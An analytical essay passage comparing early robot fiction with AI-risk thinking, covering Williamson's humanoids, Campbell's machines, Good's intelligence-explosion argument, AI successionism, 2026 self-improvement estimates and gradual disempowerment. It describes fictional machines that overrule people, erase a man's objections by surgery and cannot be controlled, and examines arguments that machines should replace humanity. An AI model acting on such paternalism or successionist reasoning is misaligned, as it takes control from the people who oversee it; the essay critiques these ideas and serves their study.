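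The humanoids cook better than Underhill's wife, so she no longer cooks, and they consider the kitchen knives dangerous anyway. His daughter gives up the violin because the humanoids play so much better. The new doors have no handles, since a humanoid is always there to open them. The humanoids forbid people to drive and consider most sports and laboratory work too risky. Whenever Underhill objects, they politely refer him to the Prime Directive.

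Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His discoveries had led to a devastating war on the planet Wing IV, and he built the humanoids so that people could never hurt each other again. He was afraid that someone would turn them into weapons, so he made sure that no human, including himself, could change their directive. When he saw what they were doing, he could no longer stop them. He has been trying for years to destroy the central machine on Wing IV that controls them. With Underhill's help he builds a new weapon, but it fails because the humanoids have prepared for it.

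The humanoids then operate on Sledge's brain. He wakes up cheerful and believes their explanation that a tumour had been giving him delusions. Underhill understands that they will do the same to him if he seems unhappy. On the way home he tells his humanoid that everything is wonderful, and he sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

The directive includes both obedience and guardianship, and Underhill's trouble starts because the humanoids always put guardianship first. If preventing harm outranks every wish, then the smallest risk outranks the strongest wish. A cook may love cooking more than anything else and have only a one-in-a-million chance of cutting herself badly tomorrow, but the humanoids will still take her knife. Even parents let their children take small risks to do things they love. Asimov's Laws also put preventing harm first, and a robot that applied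 them strictly, with a broad idea of harm, would behave much like a humanoid.

The operation also removes the best evidence that anything is wrong. People usually find out whether they are helping someone by asking, but the humanoids operate on anyone who complains. Everyone therefore says they are happy, and a visitor could not tell that Underhill says so out of fear.

Humanity survives in "With Folded Hands ...", and the machines guard it so carefully that it may last longer than in any of the other stories. The story is therefore a limiting case, in which the machines succeed completely at keeping people alive but leave them nothing to live for. Williamson later connected it with the atomic bomb, another invention whose makers had meant well. The sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), began as a magazine serial in which some people fight back with psychic powers. Campbell had suggested those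 powers, and had given similar ones to the rebels in "Rebellion" more than ten years earlier.

### Where the argument fails

| Story | Machines built to serve keep serving | No greed without a history of struggle | Redesign keeps the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Fails | Partly supported, since the revolt follows added feelings | Not tested |
| "The Last Evolution" | Holds for F-2 | Holds for the older machines, though the first sphere attacks without greed | Fails with the first sphere |
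| "The Mentanicals" | Fails | Not clear | Not clear |
| "The Machine" | Holds until it leaves, and it leaves in order to help | Holds | Holds, but the Machine changes its idea of helping |
| "Runaround" | Holds, by rule | Not tested | Not tested |
| "With Folded Hands ..." | Holds | Holds | Holds, because Sledge fixed the directive |

Sledge's humanoids satisfy all three of Campbell's premises. They never stop serving, they want nothing for themselves, and their purpose stays the same as they spread from planet to planet. The argument must therefore be missing a premise: that the purpose is good and the machines understand it as people would. Campbell's Machine may also fail to meet this premise, because it can revise its idea of what helps people. It can correct an early mistake this way, but nothing prevents it from deciding that a great many people should die for the good of the race.

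People in both stories also cannot overrule the machines. The Machine announces its decision to leave after the air cars have stopped, and no one on Earth can order it to stay. The humanoids will obey almost any order except an order to leave people alone. Obedience would have saved lives here, even though it looked like the crudest of the friendly qualities. I. J. Good later asked for something like it. In a passage quoted in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, he wrote that a machine cleverer than any human must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Sledge had removed that safeguard on purpose, because he had just seen what people did with a powerful invention they controlled and thought his machines would be kinder.

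## Outlasting humanity and inheriting from it

Williamson's humanoids will never let humanity die out. In stories where it does, the machines left behind range from taxis waiting in an empty city to beings that call themselves humanity's heirs. The last humans often take comfort in thinking that something of theirs will survive, though machines like the taxis offer little comfort.

Four questions help to tell whether machines inherit from humanity or only outlast it. The first is whether they reproduce, since otherwise what they carry is lost when they wear out. The second is whether they improve, because machines that only copy themselves can preserve what people left them but can't add to it or adapt when their surroundings change. The third is whether they remember their makers. The fourth is whether they have aims of their own that they pursue without orders, since a machine without them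 would store human knowledge but not use it.

Machines can inherit from humanity even if the answers to the four questions aren't all yes. For example, they can carry on human knowledge without knowing where it came from.

### "Night"

The contents page of the October 1935 issue of Astounding Stories lists "Night" as the long-awaited sequel to "Twilight". In the story, the pilot Bob Carter climbs to 45,000 feet to test a coil he hopes will cancel gravity. His plane crashes with nobody in it. That night, a farmer guarding the wreck finds Carter there, blue from lack of oxygen. The coil had distorted time instead of gravity, and Carter has spent about a week many billions of years in the future.

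Carter landed in snow made of frozen air, under a huge red sun that gave no warmth. He was near a city that he thought had been dead for twenty billion years. Its machines could repair and duplicate themselves, and their designers meant them to last forever, but the cold stopped them. Their controls depended on electrical resistance, which some metals lose completely near absolute zero. When a part failed, the repair machines replaced it, and the new part failed in the same way. Carter found the machines motionless around the breaks in the city, with the rubble stacked neatly on trucks and the new beams half attached.

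These machines copied well, but the design they copied no longer worked, and none of them could change it. A city that reproduces without improving can last only as long as conditions stay roughly as its designers expected.

Carter used the city's last stored power to call Neptune, choosing an outer planet because its machines must have been built for cold. A small ship arrived with warm air inside and a golden metal globe, four feet across, at the controls. The globe told him telepathically that its kind were "the ultimate development of man's machines". Each new machine inherits all the memories of those it replaces. The machines on Neptune therefore reproduce, which the Dynamic Subspace summary leaves unclear. But their memories of humanity lie beneath those of "a billion centuries", too far back for the globe to reach.

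This forgetting may explain a discrepancy in the story. According to the globe, the last humans died out while the sun was still in its original state. Yet on Earth, Carter had seen the small bodies of people who froze to death in their city, huddled over a heater with fear on their faces. Either Campbell lost track of his dates, or some people lived on for an immense time and the machines on Neptune forgot them.

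The globe gives two reasons for letting humanity end. Humanity was almost gone when the machines first appeared, and they did not yet know how to save it. The globe also says it was "better, wiser" for man to die out than to sink lower, because living things rise under pressure and decline without it. Dynamic Subspace says the machines drop humanity as "so much dead weight", which seems harsh if the first reason is true. But if the machines couldn't save anyone, they hardly needed the second reason, and giving it makes the first seem suspect.

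The second reason is also weak on its own. The globe says humanity would have lost its "high estate" in "another brief million years", which is about three times as long as our species has existed. Many generations could have lived contentedly in that time. The machines have no rivals either, so if living without pressure is a reason to let a race end, it could apply to them too.

The thinking machines may want to end. Unlike the cities on Neptune, which keep running without intelligence, they have a single function, curiosity, and they have investigated for so long that almost nothing is left to investigate. The remaining problem is how to keep going when the energy runs out, and in Carter's account they would rather not solve it. Their structure compels them to try, but they hope to fail, because running out of energy is the only way they can ever stop.

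Neptune has the last hydrogen in the solar system, and the machines power themselves by building it into heavier elements. They also know how to annihilate matter completely, as F-2 does in "The Last Evolution", but in this story the reaction spreads uncontrollably to all matter within reach. To feed Carter, they restarted a machine unused for more than a billion years. His meals consumed an appreciable fraction of their fuel, and he suspects they were glad.

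This wish to stop is mostly Carter's inference. The globe says only that the machines cannot end as man did, because going on is "automatic with us". But Carter's reading explains why machines with so little fuel would use it to provide a visitor's dinner.

Carter says that whoever or whatever designed them "gave them function and forgot purpose". If "Night" follows directly from "Twilight", the designers were the old thinking machines, and Kenlin was the one who forgot purpose, because he asked them only for a curious machine. A curious person also wants food, sleep and company, and her curiosity often helps her get them. Kenlin passed on the one quality he thought humanity had lost, but without any other wants for it to serve.

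### Robots that cannot build

Joseph Kelleam's "Rust" (1939) is about the last three robots on Earth. *"Rust" by Joseph E. Kelleam* (Harris, 2020) identifies them as X-120, G-3a and L-1716, "huge hulking killing machines over twelve feet tall". According to Tell Tale Books, robots of this kind wiped out the people who had made them for battle. The survivors are now rusting, and they try but fail to design and build more robots before it is too late.

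Black Gate's *A Whole World of Metal Men?* attributes the failure to the robots' makers, who gave them the ability to kill but not to create. The robots at the end of *R.U.R.* face a similar problem because they have lost a formula, but the problem is broader for Kelleam's robots because nobody meant them to make anything. Yet they have more of what an heir needs than the machines on Neptune do. They know who made them and badly want something for themselves, but this knowledge and desire will disappear with the third robot.

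Harris was surprised at how much the story moved him, since its robots are not cute. Several readers who replied to him had remembered it since school. They probably sympathise largely because the robots want successors and try to build them but can't, a misfortune people recognise.

### Robots that have forgotten

Robert Moore Williams's story of inheritance came out a year before "Rust", in the September 1938 issue of *Astounding*, according to Author Wars' *Robots Return*. Three robots travel to Earth from a distant planet to find out where their ancestors came from, and are surprised to learn that humans designed those ancestors. Thousands of years earlier, people fleeing a dying Earth had taken robots with them into space. The people died on the voyage, but the robots settled on another world, reproduced, and evolved into the kind that has now come back.

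Before the visit, these robots are already humanity's heirs in one sense, because they descend from human designs, but they don't know it. Afterwards they also know where they came from. Like Darwin's readers, they learn that they have animal ancestors, though theirs built them on purpose. Author Wars' *Robot's Return*, an entry for the story under a slightly different title, lists a reprint in *Anthropology Through Science Fiction*. The story is a reasonable choice for that anthology, since the robots study humanity much as people study a vanished tribe.

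Williams does not explain why the robots forgot something so important. Lester del Rey supplied an answer in a prequel, "Though Dreamers Die", which *Astounding* published in February 1944. In it, a plague has destroyed humanity and followed the last refugees onto their ship. When the ship reaches a new planet, only one man, Jorgen, is left to lead the robots. He decides that they should carry on without him and has their memory of humans erased, so that they will start as a free people rather than as servants whose masters have died.

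Jorgen wants human ambitions to continue but is willing to let humanity itself be forgotten. This is generous, because most people who leave something behind want some credit for it. It is also high-handed, because he decides for the robots that they will lose their own past as well as their makers'. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands ..." do something very similar to Sledge's brain, also for his own good.

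In Clifford Simak's City stories, which began in *Astounding* in 1944, dogs inherit Earth from humanity. Most people leave for Jupiter, where they take on the bodies of a native animal and find life so much better that they don't come back. A member of the Webster family has altered the dogs so that they can speak, and robots serve as their hands. Jenkins, the Websters' old robot butler, helps the dogs build a peaceful society and tries to keep them from learning human habits of violence. The robots in these stories act more as caretakers than as heirs. When Simak collected the stories as a book in 1952, he added notes by dog scholars who doubt that human beings ever existed.

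By 1953, robots outliving people had become almost a standard ending. Martin Greenberg included "Rust" and "Robots Return" in his anthology *The Robot and the Man* that year. He arranged the stories, nine from *Astounding* and one from *Galaxy*, to read as a single history from the first thinking machine to a far future in which robots have outlived their makers. He also altered the texts to make them fit, which the reviewer Mark Reinsberg called "a doubtful practice".

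The stories themselves differ a good deal when the four questions are put to them.

| Machines | Reproduce | Improve | Remember their makers | Have aims of their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caretakers in "Twilight" | Yes, by identical replacement | No | No sign of it | No |
| City machines on Earth in "Night" | Yes, until the cold stops them | No | No sign of it | No |
| Curious machines on Neptune in "Night" | Yes | No sign of it now | Barely | Curiosity, and perhaps a wish to stop |
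| Robots in "Rust" | They try and fail | No | Yes | Yes, to build successors |
| Robots in "Robots Return" | Yes | Yes | Only after visiting Earth | Yes |
| Machines in "The Last Evolution" | Yes | Yes, up to the beings of force | Yes | Yes |

The caretakers in "Twilight" and the city on Earth in "Night" only outlast humanity. The machines on Neptune are a borderline case of inheritance, because they keep one human quality and have lost nearly everything else. The machines in "The Last Evolution" most clearly inherit from humanity, and it is also the story in which a human argues that his own race is better gone.

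### Roal's case for extinction

Roal makes his argument under the black dome, after the Outsiders have killed everyone except him and Trest. He first says it is a pity that people would not spread to other planets. Trest replies that Earth suited them best, then wonders whether being alive is worthwhile now that man and the rest of life are gone.

Roal answers that this may have been the right outcome. In Roal's view, man was always a parasite, living first on energy stored by plants and later on food made by machines. He was also a makeshift creature, subject to disease and permanent death, and an injury to one part could make him useless. The machines are "the children of men", and they can change far more quickly than any living thing. Roal concludes that man is gone "and it is better", since nature acted "economically" in removing a species that would have held the machines back and diverted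 their energies.

Every animal lives on energy stored by plants, so calling man a parasite for doing the same is not much of a criticism. Parasites in the usual sense weaken their hosts, but the machines in this story provide for people easily and happily. The machines also depend on the work of others. F-1 built F-2 by following up Roal's own guess, so Roal, at least, wasn't holding them back.

Humans are frail, but that is a reason to treat them, not to be glad that they have died. Roal also exaggerates their frailty, since doctors in his time can usually revive the dead, and he calls his own 150 years "surely a good life".

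Most of the speech's emotional force comes from the phrase "children of men". Parents often find comfort in the thought that their children will outlive them, but they don't usually conclude that it would be better to die at once, or that a murderer who spares the children has helped the family. Descent from humanity also guarantees very little, since the murderous first sphere is as much a descendant as the golden one.

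Roal's point about speed has the same weakness. Machines that can change overnight can also become worse overnight. Speed is an advantage if a race is already changing for the better, and Roal assumes the machines are, perhaps because the ones he knows are kind to him.

Roal's claim that nature removed humanity is the worst of the premises, because a fleet of Outsiders from another star did it to take the planet. If he counts whatever happens as nature's judgment, he would have to say the same of the machines if the Outsiders had destroyed them too. The golden sphere, unlike Roal, condemns the invaders as a "life-form of greed" that destroyed "the great race that created us".

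Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would also require that more capable beings are worth more. People accept this about tools, because a faster lathe serves its purpose better. But a man who can do long division in his head isn't worth more than his brother who can't, and few people think a hospital should save the better mathematician first. Capability can make a being more useful to others, but it doesn't show that its life matters more, or that it matters at all. If Campbell's machines were as unconscious as Eliot's, there would be no one left on Earth whose life could go well after Roal and Trest died.

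Campbell probably thought his machines were conscious, since F-2 says those of 2538 lived "very happily, and contentedly". If they are, and millions of the beings of force live splendid lives, their existence is a very good thing. But Roal says it is *better* for humanity to be gone, so he has to compare a world of machines alone with a world of machines and people. Two million people on one planet would take almost nothing from beings that draw their energy from space itself. The world with people therefore looks better, unless their lives were bad.

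Roal would have a stronger case if he claimed less. He could say that humanity is gone through no fault of the machines, and that this is terrible but would be worse if nothing survived that remembered people or cared about what they cared about. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes the two men as consoling themselves, and this smaller claim would be enough for that.

F-2's reply comes close to it. F-2 agrees that man and life are gone but does not say that this is better, and it promises that the machines will go on "completing the dreams you dreamt". It doesn't say which dreams. Roal's were about the structure of the atom, which beings whom F-2 calls omniscient presumably already understand. Most people in 2538 cared more about games and adventures, and no one in the story carries those on. By the end of its life F-2 seems to have come to share Roal's opinion, since it is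 as dismissive of his kind as of its own.

### Bernal's mechanical people

Roal's machines replace people, whereas J. D. Bernal wanted people to become mechanical themselves. His book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* is named after three obstacles humanity faces: the physical world, the weakness of the body, and human desires and fears. He thought "mechanical man" was "more in the true tradition of a further evolution", despite seeming to break with organic evolution.

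Bernal also gave these people machinery that reproduces. He imagined hollow globes about ten miles across, built mainly from asteroids, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. Each globe would heal its own protective skin and recycle all its waste, like an enormous single-celled plant. It could build another globe inside itself, extend itself in a spiral as some molluscs do, or assemble a new one alongside and release it. As the globes multiplied, they would grow different from one another and compete for sunlight and meteoric matter, until one left the solar system in search of more. This is close to Butler's society of machines, except that human colonists live permanently inside it.

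Bernal also expected people to create artificial life, but he thought they would keep it as an aid to human activity and let it evolve freely only in experiments. Under those limits, people would not have built F-1, or at least would not have let it build F-2 unsupervised.

His scheme has the great advantage that nobody has to die for it. Someone who replaces a failing heart, and later an eye, still remembers who she was before. Friends can ask her at every stage whether she is glad she did it, and people can stop if the process goes badly. In Roal's version, the humans who might object are dead, so no human can confirm the machines' claim that they are completing anyone's dreams.

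Gradual change is not a complete safeguard, however. The humanoids removed Sledge's objections in one operation, but a hundred small improvements could remove a person's objections just as thoroughly, even if each step seemed reasonable to her after the one before. By the end, she might remember her original self but share none of its concerns. Whether humanity would have survived in her depends partly on what we want to survive.

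Bernal admitted that mechanisation had already aroused "distaste and hatred", but he regarded this mainly as a barrier to overcome. He thought humanity might divide into two races, one that stayed natural and one that followed technology. The mechanical race might then turn the Earth into a human zoo, managed so cleverly that its inhabitants would not realise they were in one. The natural people would be in the position Butler described in 1863, comfortable under the care of something stronger and unable to do much if that care stopped.

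### The dispute since *Mind Children*

The roboticist Hans Moravec combined Roal's and Bernal's ideas in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to take over human culture and eventually outgrow their makers, and he thought people should regard the machines as their children. He also described a way for people to join them. A robot surgeon would replace a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time, while the patient stayed awake and confirmed that nothing felt different.

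Moravec mostly offered a forecast, with some parental pride. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in his paper "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives than their own, they should be willing to engineer their own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to those beings. This gives a reason, which Roal lacked, why the two races should not simply live side by side. The argument assumes that resources are scarce enough for people's share to make a large difference, and that we should add up the good in all lives and choose the greater total, whoever has to make way for it. Many philosophers reject the second assumption because they think people have claims of their own that a better-off replacement doesn't cancel.

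The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), has argued since 2023 that people should prepare for machines to succeed them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that this is inevitable because no single authority governs the world, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power in the long run. Sutton added that people can choose whether to see such machines as their offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified. But seeing the machines as offspring wouldn't make them resemble people, and their succession could be unwelcome even if it is inevitable.

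Others accept the idea of a successor but set conditions. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in 2025, argues for a "worthy successor", which must be conscious and must keep developing new abilities and kinds of value. The curious machines on Neptune would probably not meet the second condition.

Critics doubt that anyone could ensure even the first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a possible society that is technologically advanced but has no conscious members, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can't control what goals their systems acquire in training. If they are right, the machines that replaced humanity would be unlikely to care about fulfilling anyone's dreams.

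In "The Memetics of AI Successionism" (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks why the idea attracts people. He suggests that the risk of human extinction is painful to think about, especially for those who work on AI, and that ideas spread more easily when they recast the loss as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Roal described it in all three ways within a few minutes, though he had more reason than most to call it inevitable, because the Outsiders had already killed nearly everyone.

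## How close the stories come to the intelligence-explosion argument

In "The Last Evolution", Roal says that machines can leap ahead overnight because he watched one do it the night before. In 1965 I. J. Good argued for a similar belief in one short paragraph of a long technical paper. His argument doesn't depend on an invasion, only on a machine that thinks better than people do.

### Good's argument

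Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spends most of his pages on how groups of brain cells might store meaning, because he expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial network of them. The famous paragraph, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints in full, makes four claims:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
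2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first claim is a definition and the second is hard to deny. The third needs a reason, since a machine could be cleverer than people and still be unable to improve on itself. The likely reason is that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If it is a far better designer than they are, it ought to be able to improve on their work, including itself.

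Good's argument could fail if people had already built something close to the best possible machine. It could also fail because Good compares the machine with any one person, while hundreds of engineers might have spent decades building it. A machine that outdoes any one of them might not outdo the whole group, though its owners could probably solve this by running several hundred copies.

The fourth claim is the weakest. Good leaves out a step, presumably that the better machines are also better designers and so design still better ones, and he never says why this should happen quickly. He had been sure of an explosion for years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, imagined people using a machine costing perhaps $100 million to design a better one, and wrote that an explosion "will clearly occur". Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*,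 already used the word "unquestionably". In a note to the 1962 essay, he defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", but he gives no reason to expect progress that fast.

In 1965, Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to control it. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the quotation just before this condition, which makes the claim sound unconditional. The condition is odd because people would have to trust the machine before they could rely on its advice about control. It also covers only the first machine, although later ones would be more powerful and do most of the designing.

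In 1959 Good wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to human extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He was asking for benevolent machines, whereas in 1965 he wanted docile ones that people could control. Campbell's machines mostly do aim to serve human beings, but the people in his stories lack that control.

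### The stories beside the argument

| Good's argument | "The Last Evolution" | "The Machine" | "Automata" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine surpasses people in every intellectual activity | Not F-1, which needs Roal's guess, but probably the golden sphere | Probably, though it misjudges what people need | Implied |
| Designing machines is one of these activities | Yes | Yes, and its builders assign it | Yes |
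| The machine designs better ones | Yes | Yes, by improving itself | It designs its offspring, which may not be better designers |
| This repeats, faster and faster | It repeats, then slows and stops | Yes | Not stated |
| Machines leave people far behind | Yes, though the Outsiders kill most of the people | Yes | Yes, and humanity dies out |
| The machine is docile enough to control | It is kind, but nobody controls it | Nobody can overrule it | No |

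Campbell's "The Machine" comes closest. It describes a machine that speeds up as it improves itself, and it appeared thirty years before Good's paper. Campbell presents this as something that happened once, on a planet of Sirius, while Good claims that it would follow from building any sufficiently intelligent machine. Good's claim is much bolder, so it needs a supporting argument, which Campbell's story did not.

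"Automata" is the furthest of the three from the intelligence-explosion argument. Machines take over the work of design, as Good expected, but Wright's story hardly depends on how long each generation takes.

### Where Campbell and Good differ

F-1 is not ultraintelligent by Good's definition, because Roal guesses better than it does, but it still builds a better machine. Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires, since a machine could design machines well and still be very bad at writing songs. Improvement could therefore begin earlier than he supposed, while machines still need some human help.

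Good says that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people have the advantage in imagination. This is almost the division of labour in "The Last Evolution". But Good was comparing people with the computers of his day, and an ultraintelligent machine would by definition have to surpass people in imagination too. In a note at the end of Good's essay, an editor of the 1962 volume suggests that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, such as psychical research, because they can get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

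The invasion matters much less to Good's argument than to Campbell's plot. Good's machine improves its design because people teach it how it works and ask it for something larger and more economical. In 1962 Good wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. This problem would apply to F-1, which doesn't survive making F-2, but not to the machine in "The Machine", which remains in existence throughout.

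Good and Campbell also measure progress differently. In "The Last Evolution" each leap in intelligence comes with a new kind of memory and usually a new source of energy, so it is hard to tell how much of F-2's success comes from better thinking and how much from more power. In his main example from 1962, Good supposes that people first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with that of the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. All three could use the same kinds of parts, with more of them, better organised, in the more intelligent machines.

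In 1959 Good expected people to have little warning. He thought that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was near a critical size, so the time between having no very good machine and having a great many would be short. He valued research on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this period and give people a chance to adapt. People in "The Last Evolution" have done research alongside thinking machines for a century, but they still have only a couple of days to adapt to beings of force.

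Campbell's line of machines ends with beings that F-2 calls omniscient. Good also considered whether intelligence has a limit. He mentioned that a brain with too many cells might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", as a business can grow too large to run, though he thought there were better explanations for why people aren't cleverer. In 1962 he called it "odds on" that machine intelligence would not stop at the level of uninspired human work. If it did, he wrote, the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred men and women, who might then find a way for machines to get past that level. Campbell had earlier used the same remedy, selective breeding, in "Rebellion".

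### How long each generation takes

Neither Good nor Campbell says how the time needed for each new design changes from one generation to the next, though the speed of an explosion depends on it.

Suppose a machine takes one day to design its successor. If each later design takes half as long as the one before, the total time in days is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which stays under two days however many designs there are. If every design takes a day, ten of them take ten days. If each is so much harder that it takes twice as long as the one before, progress soon almost stops.

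| Time for each design | Ten designs take | Twenty designs take |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | Two days, less about three minutes | Two days, less about a sixth of a second |
| One day | 10 days | 20 days |
| Twice as long as the last | 1,023 days, or nearly three years | About 2,870 years |

The machine gets better at designing in every row, but in the last row the difficulty of the problems grows faster than its ability to solve them. So a reader can accept that machines will design machines, each better than the last, without expecting an intelligence explosion.

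The first row has its own problem, because its twentieth design takes a sixth of a second. A machine might think of a new design that quickly, but it would also have to build and test it. F-2 needs most of a day to put up a power plant before it can make the first sphere.

Campbell's phrase in "The Machine" about advancing "more and more rapidly" doesn't settle the matter either. Design times of one day, half a day, a third of a day and so on also keep getting shorter, but their total grows without limit, so the machine could never complete an unlimited number of designs in a fixed time. Ten designs would take nearly three days and a million would take about two weeks, which would still be astonishing.

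Later writers have defended all three patterns in the table. In "Staring into the Singularity" (1996), Eliezer Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of research and that the computers start doing the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued for something closer to the steady pattern in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017). He pointed out that science already improves its own tools but advances at a roughly constant pace, because harder problems and the difficulty of coordinating more people offset the gains. Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves predicted slowing in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011). They thought each step towards understanding intelligence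 would reveal more complexity, an effect they called the complexity brake.

Yudkowsky's version is the clearest, but it assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought. Other fields provide good evidence against this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress takes more and more researchers.

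Progress depends on how much each design improves on the last, as well as on the number of designs. If the first new design gained ten points on some test, the second five and the third two and a half, an endless series of them would never gain more than twenty points in total. If instead each design is twice as capable as the last, the pace of growth depends on how long each one takes. When design times halve, the daily gain in capability quadruples with every design. When they stay constant, the daily gain doubles, so capability grows at a steady percentage rate. When they double, the machines gain the same amount every day, and each doubling of capability takes longer than the one before.

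Cunningham and colleagues draw the same distinctions for AI research in terms of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power an algorithm needs to reach a given ability. They ask how much the rate of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent. If it rises by more than 1 percent, progress speeds up by itself. If it rises by exactly 1 percent, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if by less, progress gradually dies out. They quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or something else slows the process.

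### AI research in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were using their own systems to help build the next ones, so researchers could look for signs that progress was speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as the point when AI alone is enough to make progress faster, without more people or more computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in a finite time, a stricter meaning than Good's.

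They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of these three numbers is greater than one:

- The growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the result is about 1.
- The proportion by which one more point on the index increases research effort. This is the number that nobody knows.
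- The number of points gained as algorithms become more efficient. This is about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement.

The unknown number therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. At that level, one extra point makes research about 15 percent more productive, which makes the algorithms about 15 percent more efficient, and the better algorithms add about one more point, just enough to keep the process going.

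To estimate the unknown number, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The earlier model gave engineers no clear benefit. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is roughly 4. Each point would then lead to somewhat more than half a point, which would lead to about a third of a point, and so on. These additional gains would shrink toward zero and total a little over one point.

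The paper describes this as a rough calculation, and the answer changes a good deal with the inputs. It lists other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, from 2.5 times a year for the main stage of training the largest models to ten times a year for the whole process. The threshold rises to about 18 percent with the first figure and falls to about 7 percent with the second, in which case the estimate of 9 percent would be enough. However, research effort has probably also been growing faster lately, which would push the threshold back up.

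The fourfold gain is also probably too high, as the authors say, because it comes from people judging their own productivity. A survey of technical workers by METR, the research organisation where Cunningham works, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4 percent a point, which is below either threshold. It therefore seems reasonable to conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though this conclusion could be out of date fairly soon. The authors think each extra point has been helping more than the last, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

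Cunningham and colleagues also report other figures from the companies, which mostly show how much the companies use AI. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both increases are large, but an engineer can add eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, and a company can devote more computing power to a tool because it expects the tool to be useful later.

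Anthropic's comparison of Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers bears more directly on Roal. Models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Choosing what to try next is the sort of work Campbell thought people would keep longest. Other evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues describe one study in which reviewers rated research ideas from AI highly compared with human ones, and another that found AI systems weak at both judging ideas and carrying them out.

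If people do keep an advantage in some part of the work, that part could limit the rest. Suppose training a model takes two steps of an hour each, and AI cuts one of them to a second. The total falls to just over an hour, and speeding up the fast step further will make little difference. Some steps also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's power can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows. The three days of progress in "The Last Evolution" look more like a growth spurt than an explosion.

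Computing power could be another limit. Researchers need it to test their ideas as well as to train the finished model, so cleverer AI might only add to the ideas waiting to be tested. But better AI also earns money, which buys more chips. Campbell comes closest to this second kind of feedback when F-2 builds a power plant so that it can build something better. F-2 also has an empty planet to build on, whereas in America local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

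Cunningham and colleagues quote forecasts of different events. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In August 2025 experts gave a median chance of 20 percent, and skilled general forecasters 8 percent, that a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Clark's prediction could come true without that faster growth. Machines would then be designing machines, much as in the first three claims of Good's argument, but the fourth claim would still be in doubt.

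### Gradual disempowerment

The stories of human decline don't depend on fast improvement. "Gradual Disempowerment," a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, likewise describes a slow loss of human influence that requires no sudden leap in intelligence and no plot by the machines.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) starts from the fact that firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives those in charge a reason to treat people reasonably well, even when they would rather not. That reason disappears if AI does the work, makes most of the decisions and fights the wars. People may still have votes and savings, but their wishes will count for less. Companies and countries that keep people in charge may also lose to those that don't, so it would be hard for anyone to stop handing control to AI.

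The likeness to "The Machine Stops" and "Twilight" is obvious. Nobody attacks anyone, each convenience seems sensible when it arrives, and by the time people might object, they can no longer do much about it.

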